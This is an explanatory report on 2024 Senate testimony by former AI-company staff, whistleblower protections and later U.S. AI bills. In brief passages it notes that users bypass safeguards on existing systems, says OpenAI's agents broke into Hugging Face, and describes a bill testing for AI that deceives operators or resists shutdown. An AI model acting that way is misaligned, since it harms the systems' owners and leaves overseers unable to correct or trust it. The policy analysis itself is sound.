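William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could understand and control AI systems, then resigned in February 2024. His most specific allegation, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

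Amodei had warned of model theft in July 2023, and Saunders said it could have happened at OpenAI, the best-known AI company. Saunders offered no documents and did not claim that anyone had stolen a model. But an auditor with access to OpenAI's security records could have checked his allegation, and Congress could have demanded those records. He plausibly attributed the problem to OpenAI's reluctance to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers.

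He described a similar pressure on testing, where the company told customers when to expect a product and that date limited the time for safety work. He acknowledged that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities, but said it had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigour. His evidence was about the testing process, and he did not name a dangerous ability that a rushed test had missed or any harm that had resulted.

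Blumenthal read out a statement by Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future systems before leaving for Anthropic. Leike had written that OpenAI was not on course to solve security and safety problems. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, agreed and said OpenAI was unprepared for models that could help novices make biological weapons, partly because users could still bypass the restrictions on every existing system. Leike's team had closed after its leaders and many of its researchers resigned. Outsiders could confirm the closure but could not easily tell whether the team had received too little computing power or too few staff.

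### What companies reward

Margaret Mitchell, who had founded Google's Ethical AI team, explained in *Written Testimony* (2024) that employees won promotions and pay rises by launching things. Preventing harm was rewarded much less, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She told the hearing that people who worked on safety therefore tended to stay in junior positions and had little say in the company's important decisions.

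She had tried to use the system instead of fighting it. She and her colleagues invented the "model card", a document that states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A team could launch a model card like any other product, so preparing one counted as an achievement. Model cards have since become common, which supports her view that incentives matter, but their popularity doesn't show that they change companies' decisions about whether to release a model.

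David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, told a similar story. He said an acquaintance at Facebook had avoided teams like his because staff could never "show impact" in performance reviews. Both of Harris's former teams had closed by 2024. Neither he nor Mitchell produced promotion figures, but they described the same problem at different companies, which makes their evidence stronger than either account alone.

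Mitchell also criticised developers for collecting as much training data as possible and rarely examining it, which meant they did not know what a model was likely to learn. In 2015, she showed an AI system photographs of a huge explosion at an English oil depot, which had injured dozens of people. Its output described the scene as great, because people had mostly written cheerful things about the pictures in its training data. She argued that better study of training data could help predict extreme dangers as well as bias. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can do things unlike anything in its data, so inspecting the data would not find every danger.

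Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation fails because a responsible company loses customers to a less responsible one. In 2018 Facebook showed fewer viral videos and promoted posts from friends. TikTok took over much of the viral video market, and Facebook and Instagram later brought similar videos back to compete. This fits his argument, though TikTok might have grown just as fast if Facebook had changed nothing.

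Harris had better evidence about image generators. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that data used to train such systems contained child sexual abuse material. Several companies then promised to prevent this, but a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the material stayed online for months. Shortly before the hearing, Harris asked companies about that version for an article, and Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face. Dozens of other copies remained, and he said Hugging Face had chosen not to remove them.

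Mitchell, who was testifying beside Harris and was by then Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, said she had not known this and offered to follow it up. She was appearing in a personal capacity, but the exchange showed that a former insider at one company may be a current insider at another. Harris's allegation was unusually easy to verify because anyone could look for the copies.

### Dangerous conduct that is legal

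Suppose an engineer learns that a company cut short its tests of whether a model can help people make biological weapons, in order to meet a launch date. If no law requires the tests, cutting them short may be legal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report particular kinds of illegal conduct, such as an employee who reports securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so these laws might not protect the engineer. The engineer could argue that the company had misled investors about safety, but would be risking a career on that argument.

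Toner told Blumenthal that people in this position should not have to guess whether their worry was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC. Most American employees also work "at will", so an employer can fire them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Mitchell said a company could easily punish a whistleblower and give another reason, which made existing protections "virtually meaningless" as far as she could tell. She is a computer scientist, not an employment lawyer, and she probably overstated the problem, since some whistleblowers do win cases. But winning takes money and time, and she pointed out that someone who has just lost a job may have neither.

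Saunders wanted the law to protect employees who report a serious risk to society, whether or not it is illegal. He also wanted the government to name a contact who understood AI and could act on their reports. Mitchell suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions before deciding what to do.

Blumenthal called Toner's explanation "really important". He agreed that failing to develop safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal, and that a strict reading of whistleblower law might therefore not cover it. He did not promise a bill or say how the law should define a reportable risk. He then asked whether companies paid and promoted people for safety work.

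### OpenAI's departure agreements

Saunders testified that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, which would stop them criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone that they had signed it.

A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, which protects confidential information such as the design of an unreleased model. It might prevent a former employee from saying that OpenAI neglected safety, even when relying only on public facts. Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders could have taken former employees' silence to mean they had no complaints.

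Vox had reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman then said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights an employee has already earned. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. This answered the immediate complaint, but the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out, and it had worked best while nobody outside the company knew about it.

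Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They said employees should be free to go public if no adequate process existed, but accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. They were asking for promises, which a company could break as easily as the voluntary commitments that Harris criticised.

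### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long interest in whistleblowers, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five other senators, including Hawley but not Blumenthal. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which deals with employment law. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would lead a matching bill in the House.

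The bill addresses the problem Toner described. It would protect workers who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Under the Senate text, workers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and the protections would also cover contractors and former employees.

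A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could usually take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

Saunders's report about GPT-4 would match the bill's definition of a security lapse almost exactly. The bill less clearly covers a report of a rushed test, because the employee might know only that the company had not looked for a danger properly, and a court might decide that an unknown danger was not "specific".

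The bill would protect reports to Congress, regulators, law enforcement and managers, but not statements to journalists or the public. An agreement like OpenAI's could therefore still restrict a former employee's public criticism, but it could not take away the right to warn a senator. The bill also does not create the expert contact point that Saunders and Mitchell wanted. A worker could safely report a dangerous model to an agency where nobody understood the problem or had the power to stop the release.

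Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action after the committee received it. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by January 2027.

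### Audits and licences

All four witnesses wanted more outside scrutiny of AI companies, but only Harris argued for licensing them.

| Witness | Testing and audits | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Required audits for some AI systems | A federal authority that could license auditors |
| Saunders | Outside tests before and after release, with shared results | An independent oversight body, but no explicit call for licences |
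| Mitchell | Audits by outsiders who agree to keep company secrets | No licence; companies should have to show results, such as fair treatment of different groups |
| Harris | No exemption from AI laws for open-weight models | Licences and registration for AI systems and the companies that make them |

Under Toner's proposal, the government would license the auditors who check AI companies, but the companies would not need permission to release a model. The auditors could see confidential material and tell the public whether a company was being truthful. This could work well against false claims, but it would not stop a company from honestly disclosing a serious danger and releasing the model anyway, unless Congress also banned that. Toner praised Blumenthal and Hawley's work on the framework in general terms, as an example of preparing for stronger oversight later.

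Saunders wanted requirements to become stricter when tests found a dangerous ability in a model. A company would know what protections such a model would need before building it, and harmless models would not face the strictest rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published voluntary policies of this kind. The weakness, by his own account, was that testing was often rushed, and if a company's tests missed a dangerous ability, the stricter rules would not apply.

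John Kennedy asked what good a licence would do. Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's code. When Kennedy asked what the code would say, Harris said AI systems should be designed so that they could not harm people, discriminate or give harmful advice. Few companies could promise all that. A doctor's licence, like the driving licence in Smith's comparison, also belongs to a person rather than a company. Kennedy then asked whether this required a new agency, and Harris mentioned a law professor's proposal to let people sue AI engineers for malpractice.

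An attendee writing in CITP Blog's *How to Conduct AI Oversight* thought the witnesses' many analogies helped lay people understand the issues. But Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people did not understand them and that "many times, neither do I".

Dick Durbin doubted that the government could regulate companies it did not understand. Mitchell said it could hire experts but had to compete with pay packages of a million dollars. Toner knew people who wanted to work for the government but had given up on its hiring process. She thought that fixing that process and replacing very old computers might help even if Congress could not match private salaries.

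Blumenthal's replies were warm but not very specific. He thanked the witnesses for supporting the framework's principles and said he would not hold them to supporting a bill they had not seen. He hoped to have its text "very, very shortly". He did not choose between licensing developers and licensing auditors, or explain how audits would lead to a decision about release.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal adopted Toner's phrase "light touch", but admitted that people would disagree about what it meant. He said AI should meet standards of safety and effectiveness, as new drugs do. Drug approval is one of the strictest forms of regulation in the American economy, so he may have accepted her phrase without fully agreeing with her proposal.

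### What former employees could add

In July 2023 Bengio and Russell explained how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goal. Amodei knew what was happening inside a leading company, but he also ran it and had to protect its business. The 2024 witnesses could describe everyday work inside AI companies, including who got promoted, what staff signed when they left, and whether the safety team joined a project early enough to change it.

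These details supported the case for some of the framework's rules. In July 2023 Blumenthal had pointed out that a company might find an alarming fault and tell nobody. Saunders's account of the departure agreements explained why employees might also stay silent. A legal duty to report incidents would make the public less dependent on employees willing to give up a great deal of money to speak out.

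Much of this evidence was also about companies as employers, which suited Blumenthal. Frances Haugen had brought him Facebook's own documents, but the 2024 witnesses relied on their recollections, published reports and expert opinions, without a comparable set of internal files. No company was there to respond, so senators did not hear OpenAI's account of its security or launch dates.

The four witnesses' knowledge was uneven and becoming dated. Two had been at OpenAI and none had come from Anthropic. Toner had left OpenAI ten months earlier and Saunders seven. People who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think safety is poor, though they may also have looked at it most closely. Blumenthal said all four had left over safety concerns, but Harris and Mitchell did not give that reason in their testimony.

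The former insiders had no special authority on some subjects. Harris said his background was in bias, elections and deepfakes, not AGI. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence meant for an AI system, and preferred systems built for particular tasks because developers could examine them more carefully. She therefore disagreed with the direction Toner and Saunders said the industry was taking.

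Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter much to Congress. Harris had attended conferences with researchers trying to prevent human extinction, and found that they wanted much the same policies as he did: licensing, registration, liability and ways to identify AI-generated content. Blumenthal agreed and said Congress should act immediately, whatever the forecast. This is a good argument for the measures both groups support, and it helped Blumenthal keep consumer harms and catastrophic risk in one bill. But timing still affects priorities, because a new agency might need several years to hire staff and develop tests. That delay is acceptable if AGI is twenty years away, but very risky if it is three.

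### The forecasts after two years

Saunders called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, or by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When Blumenthal later invited predictions, Saunders gave at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about three years, though he thought it would probably take longer.

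Saunders testified that he had trained for years for an international programming competition, and that OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. OpenAI's announcement described real progress, but the result was less like a human victory than Saunders made it sound. Under the competition's limit of 50 submissions per problem, a version trained specially for programming finished around the middle of the field. It reached a gold-medal score only when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

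AI has progressed quickly since then. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. Its estimate was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers its present tests unreliable beyond 16 hours. The tasks are mainly software tasks, and most jobs require a success rate higher than 50%.

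In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. The system is well short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, using a more demanding definition, gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute warned that its experts were probably underestimating progress.

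Saunders's forecast is still unresolved, with less than a year left. It seems less far-fetched than it did in 2024, but nobody has shown that AI can do most human work. Toner reported that the most optimistic insiders estimated one year, which was too short.

Saunders's predictions about danger were more accurate than his predictions about general ability. He warned the senators about systems that could carry out "unprecedented kinds of cyber attacks". In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face that summer. Toner told Marsha Blackburn in 2024 that AI agents were still "pretty basic", though every leading company was working on them.

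## Which parts of the framework became bills

Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced a bill covering the whole framework. They wrote four narrower AI bills together, the first of them three months before they published the framework. None of the four had become law by December 2026. Other members of Congress took up some of the remaining parts.

| Pillar | Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
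|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No licensing bill from the two senators; the nearest is the Risk Evaluation Act, on compulsory testing | Hawley and Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Not passed; sent to the Commerce Committee |
| Legal accountability | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 14 June 2023 | Expired in January 2025 |
| Legal accountability | Take It Down Act, on sexual images published without consent | Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | January 2025 | Law since May 2025 |
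| Legal accountability; consumers | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 21 July 2025 | Not passed; sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| Legal accountability; transparency | S. 2770 and S. 3875, on AI in elections | Klobuchar | September 2023 and March 2024 | Expired in January 2025 |
| National security | Chip export limits proposed for the year-end defence bill | Members of both parties | November 2026 | Under discussion |
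| Transparency; consumers and children | GUARD Act, on chatbots | Hawley and Blumenthal | October 2025 | Not passed; approved by the Judiciary Committee in April 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. That was one of the three things the framework proposed to prohibit directly.

On national security, the framework called for limits on exporting both models and hardware, but the push in late 2026 was about hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia led members of both parties to seek tighter chip controls in the defence bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also said Congress might act on chips before the session ended.

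Two proposals from September 2026 came closer to other parts of the framework. One would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The other, a draft closer to licensing, would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

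### Section 230 and the vote in December 2023

The U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) is about a page long. It would amend Section 230 by adding a paragraph so that the law's protection would not limit civil claims or criminal charges against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It would keep one part of the protection, for services that remove offensive material in good faith.

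If a chatbot falsely told a user that her neighbour was a convicted thief, the neighbour could sue the company for defamation, and under the bill the company could not use Section 230 to get the case dismissed. He would still have to prove defamation, because the bill removes a defence without creating a new right. The bill would also help state prosecutors, because Section 230 can currently block state criminal charges but not federal ones.

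The bill's wording covers much more than chatbots. If a user wrote a defamatory post and ran it through a social network's tool for tidying up posts, the victim could argue that the case involved generative AI, even though the user had invented the lie. The definition also covers any system "capable of generating" new text or images, even if it generated nothing in the case before the court.

Techdirt's *Even If You Hate Both AI And Section 230* (2023) went too far in arguing that this drafting would basically end Section 230, because a network would still be protected for posts that its own AI had not touched. But there will be fewer such posts as companies build AI into more of their services.

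Techdirt also pointed out that the bill would be unnecessary if Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, were right that the law does not cover generative AI. A witness answered this objection well in written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The witness agreed that a chatbot's answer is the company's own content, but feared that lower courts would extend the immunity anyway, as they had with earlier technology. The witness wanted Congress to settle the question before that happened.

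In early December 2023 Hawley prepared to "hotline" the bill, which means asking every senator's office whether anyone objects to passing it without debate. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk* describes a letter opposing the bill from an unusual mix of groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. NetChoice, a technology trade association, complained that the bill had never had a hearing.

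Hawley asked for unanimous consent on the Senate floor on 13 December. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* transcribes the exchange, with hostile commentary. Hawley said a chatbot had encouraged a user to kill himself, and that the user had then done so. He presented the bill as a way to let parents go to court, and stressed that it "doesn't contain regulation".

Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected. He said the Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican, had not considered the bill or heard testimony about its effects. He also said investors had put $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, more than twice the total for the rest of the world, and he did not want lawsuits to endanger that lead. He thought Section 230's protection was too broad but feared that repealing it would lead to more censorship. He preferred to remove the protection only from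 companies that suppressed speech.

Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured letting people sue technology companies that harmed them. Cruz replied that he still did, if the liability was "focused" and "targeted". He was willing to allow lawsuits against social media companies, but not against the whole AI industry.

His complaint about procedure was partly fair. Senators had asked Altman about Section 230 in May, before the bill existed, and nobody had examined the bill's wording at a hearing. However, the Commerce Committee had had the bill for six months, and its Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, could have scheduled a hearing. The objection blocked only the attempt to bypass the usual process, but the committee never voted on the bill before it expired. According to testimony published by the Commerce Committee, Hawley later introduced similar legislation with Durbin.

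In September 2026 Hawley announced another liability bill, for AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that companies would be liable for recklessly designing an agent, and users for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to show that OpenAI knew its agents might break into other companies' systems. The Center for AI Policy proposed strict liability for the largest harms, so victims of those harms would not have had to prove such knowledge.

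### Journalism, elections and personal data

The two subcommittee hearings in early 2024 covered losses that people had suffered or feared from AI. In January, representatives of publishers and broadcasters complained that companies had trained models on their work without paying. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, defended such training as fair use, the rule in copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

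At the same hearing, Hawley described the fear that someone might manipulate a person's image and ruin their reputation. He asked whether the alternative was to file a lawsuit, and said, "Most people don't have money for that," according to his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*. The same problem weakens his Section 230 bill, because a right to sue does little for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, especially if the damages are likely to be small.

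Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in July 2025. The bill would create a new federal tort, or legal wrong, of exploiting a person's data without "express, prior consent". The sponsors meant it to stop companies from training AI on copyrighted work without permission and to protect personal information.

Anyone whose data a company had misused could sue without waiting for a regulator. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, a successful plaintiff would receive the largest of three amounts:

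- the actual damage
- three times the company's profit from the misuse
- $1,000

The court could add punitive damages and order the company to stop, and the winner would recover legal fees. A novelist might find it almost impossible to show how much profit a chatbot had made from one book, so the $1,000 minimum would often matter most. A million successful claims would cost the company at least $1 billion.

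AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025) adds that companies could not use arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep these claims out of court. States could still pass stronger laws. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal said consumers needed their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

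wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Both sponsors sat on that committee, so they could not blame another committee for the delay. The likely cost to AI companies could plausibly explain the lack of progress, but that is an inference.

The April 2024 hearing was about elections. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary that January, voters had received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls involved two of the framework's concerns, election interference and deepfakes. Hawley also used the hearing to warn about sexually explicit deepfakes.

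Klobuchar tried to pass two election bills by unanimous consent on 31 July 2024. S. 2770 would ban the most deceptive deepfakes (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770*, 2024). S. 3875, which she wrote with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would require disclaimers on political advertisements substantially generated by AI (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875*, 2024). Klobuchar said this did not include minor edits such as changing someone's hair colour.

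Neither bill passed. Both needed unanimous consent, as Hawley's own bill had in December. Klobuchar thanked Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, for supporting them, so by then Hawley's complaint that Senate leaders were holding up AI bills could not fully explain the failure.

### Chatbots and children

The GUARD Act adds detail to the framework's call for "strict limits" on generative AI for children. It would ban companies from offering AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner) to anyone under 18. Chatbots would also have to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

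The harshest penalties are criminal and would apply to companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence. Prosecutors would enforce these penalties, so enforcement would not depend on whether a family could afford a lawsuit. As introduced, the bill would also let the federal attorney general and state attorneys general bring civil cases.

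Roll Call (2026) reports that senators narrowed the bill before the committee voted. An earlier version would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of such conversations. Almost any general-purpose chatbot poses some risk, so this version could have exposed nearly every AI company to prosecution. According to Covington, the version approved on 30 April 2026 covers companies that know of the danger or recklessly disregard it.

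The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched. Blumenthal told the committee that Congress had learned a lesson about self-regulation from social media. "I'm done with 'trust us'," he said, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The committee's approval was the furthest any of the pair's four bills had advanced.

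Unlike the Section 230 bill, which had gone to the Commerce Committee, this bill went to Judiciary, where the senior Democrat, Durbin, was a co-sponsor. That probably helped, as did the bill's focus on a particular danger to children, which meant it could pass without senators first agreeing how to regulate the whole AI industry. The subject probably mattered more than the committee, because the data bill also went to Judiciary and made no progress.

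Although the vote was unanimous, Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, hoped that senators would continue to "fine-tune" the bill, the Miami Herald reported. Civil liberties and privacy groups considered its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A ban that applies only to minors also gives companies a reason to check everyone's age, which raises the same privacy problem as the Kids Online Safety Act.

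The bill also faced a competing proposal from Cruz, by now the chair of the Commerce Committee. He had proposed giving parents more control over chatbots, while Hawley and Blumenthal wanted fixed prohibitions. In August the committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package. Senators therefore had little time in an election year to choose between several bills with the same purpose.

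### Why there was no licensing bill

Blumenthal missed his target of having a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, and the Congress ended a year later without one. He and Hawley do not appear to have explained the delay publicly, so any account of the reasons is partly inference.

A senator can introduce a bill without the leadership's permission or any other senator's vote. The obstacles to passing a licensing bill therefore cannot fully explain why nobody saw its text. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Section 230 bill in June 2023 despite most of the same obstacles.

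One possible cause is the AI Insight Forums that Schumer organised in 2023. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) describe nine meetings between senators and outside guests, including technology executives, with no press or public present. The Senate published no comprehensive record. The report that eventually followed emphasised funding for AI and included little about guardrails.

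Hickok and Rotenberg argue that this secrecy helped to stall legislation because journalists and voters had little understanding of what Congress was considering. They were not neutral observers, having objected to the forums in a letter to Schumer in June 2023, but their account of what was closed to the public is credible. Their explanation works less well for licensing, because Blumenthal was holding public hearings at the same time and anyone could read what Altman, Smith and Dally had said about it.

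The forums may have done more damage by taking up time. Colleagues had a reason to wait for Schumer's report before backing a rival plan from two Judiciary Committee members. This would help explain a shortage of co-sponsors, though there is no direct evidence that anyone told Blumenthal to wait.

There is better evidence of Republican opposition. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on AI legislation, though he had an obvious interest in blaming them. When Cruz blocked the Section 230 bill, he warned against senators who wanted the government to play "a very heavy hand" in AI. That bill created no regulator, so he would almost certainly have opposed one that did.

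Industry was more divided. Microsoft and OpenAI had publicly supported licensing, while Nvidia doubted that it could work and NetChoice opposed rushing into regulation. Companies may have lobbied against a licensing bill in private, but they had no published text to criticize.

Committee jurisdiction would have been another obstacle. The Senate sent both the Section 230 bill (AGORA, 2023) and the Risk Evaluation Act (wtfvote.us, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) to the Commerce Committee, and it would probably have sent a licensing bill there too. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley sat on Commerce in 2023 and 2024, and its members had their own plan. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill on AI "innovation and accountability" in late 2023 with Klobuchar and four other senators, according to the Congressional Record.

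Senators still disagreed in November 2026 about which committees should handle AI. John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together, and Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The dispute makes it more plausible that jurisdiction would have slowed a licensing bill in 2023, although jurisdiction did not stop the senators from sending other bills to Commerce.

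The remaining possible explanations are the difficulty of writing the bill and the senators' own priorities. Blumenthal and Hawley would have had to agree on every licensing question the framework left open, while their Section 230 bill needed only one new paragraph and a definition.

Others wrote bills to create new agencies. The New England Council (2023) listed the Digital Platform Commission Act among the AI-related bills before Congress that November, and Warren and Graham had already introduced their bill to license large platforms. Later, with far fewer resources than two Senate offices, the Center for AI Policy drafted a bill to create a frontier AI agency. A licensing bill was therefore hard to write but possible, if both senators wanted it enough.

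Hawley's commitment to a new regulator is doubtful. He had proposed licences in June 2023, despite his distrust of agencies. But three months after publishing a framework that called for a new regulator, he recommended his Section 230 bill to the Senate on the grounds that it contained no regulation. Blumenthal showed more interest in a regulator, but he was also busy trying to get the Kids Online Safety Act through the Senate.

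The senators' own choices best explain the missing text, although its poor chance of passing probably influenced them. They finished the bills on lawsuits, personal data and children, which most resembled their earlier work as attorneys general. When they wrote a bill on the most advanced models in September 2025, they chose compulsory federal testing and did not call it licensing.

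## The 2025 bill for compulsory federal testing and the push for it in 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, two years after they published their framework. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Of the two senators' bills, it comes closest to licensing, but a developer that took part could release its system even if it did badly in the tests.

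The bill covers dangers that the framework had left out, including AI systems that deceive their operators, resist being shut down or "pose existential threats to humanity". The senators' statements announcing the bill were much milder, and neither mentioned loss of control. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Blumenthal said a federal body would examine models for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties", and complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market.

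### Which systems the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The framework did not define "sophisticated" models, but under the bill a company could work out before training whether its system would be covered.

The bill would not cover GPT-4, which the framework gave as an example of a model that should need a licence. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations to train, one-fifth of the bill's threshold. Leaving it out is defensible, because the public had used GPT-4 for two and a half years without a catastrophe when the bill was introduced. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers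 only the leading models.

A fixed compute threshold will become outdated, though, as Altman warned in 2023. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, as Amodei estimated, a developer in 2027 could match a 2025 system trained with 10^26 operations by using about 2.5×10^25, only slightly more than GPT-4 used. The bill would not cover the newer system. Biometric Update adds that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold from the start.

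The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it through a resolution that became law, which is almost as hard as passing a new bill. The senators may have wanted to stop a regulator from extending its own reach to smaller companies. That is a reasonable aim, but the requirement means nobody can adjust the threshold quickly.

The bill's broad definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. If a large company published an open-weight model above the threshold, a five-person start-up that substantially modified it would have the same duties as the original developer. The bill does not specify how much modification is substantial.

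### Taking part without having to pass

Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, any material needed for the testing. This could include the system's code, training data and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

The bill bans anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting these duties. To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise give people access to it outside the developer's custody. The definition expressly includes open-source releases, which the framework did not mention.

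Permission to deploy therefore depends on whether the company cooperates, not on the test results. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company whose model gave useful advice on making a dangerous virus, has a model above the threshold and hands over everything the Energy Department requests. If the department's testers find the same problem, they must give Alder a formal report that identifies the risk, but Alder can still put the model on sale as soon as it receives the report.

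The bill requires the developer, rather than its product, to comply, and the department does not approve systems. Developers have to submit information only if the department asks for it. Press accounts made the bill sound stricter. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had shown that its product complied, and Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals". Hawley's office also overstated the requirement slightly when it announced that developers would have to submit information before deployment.

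The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not limit how many requests the department can make or set a deadline for finishing a test. A Secretary alarmed by a model could keep asking for more data, and a company that released the model without answering a request would risk a fine. Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security regulation, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation (Coyle (2025), in *Review*).

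He was right about the pressure but too sure about where it would lead. The department could demand only material "necessary to carry out the program", so a developer could challenge in court a request meant only to cause delay. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The penalty for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day. It is doubtful that this would deter the largest companies, though Biometric Update thought it was enough to hurt even them and to stop them treating fines as a cost of doing business. In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.8% of its revenue. If releasing a new model early raised revenue by only 1%, the extra income of almost $1.3 million a day would cover the minimum fine.

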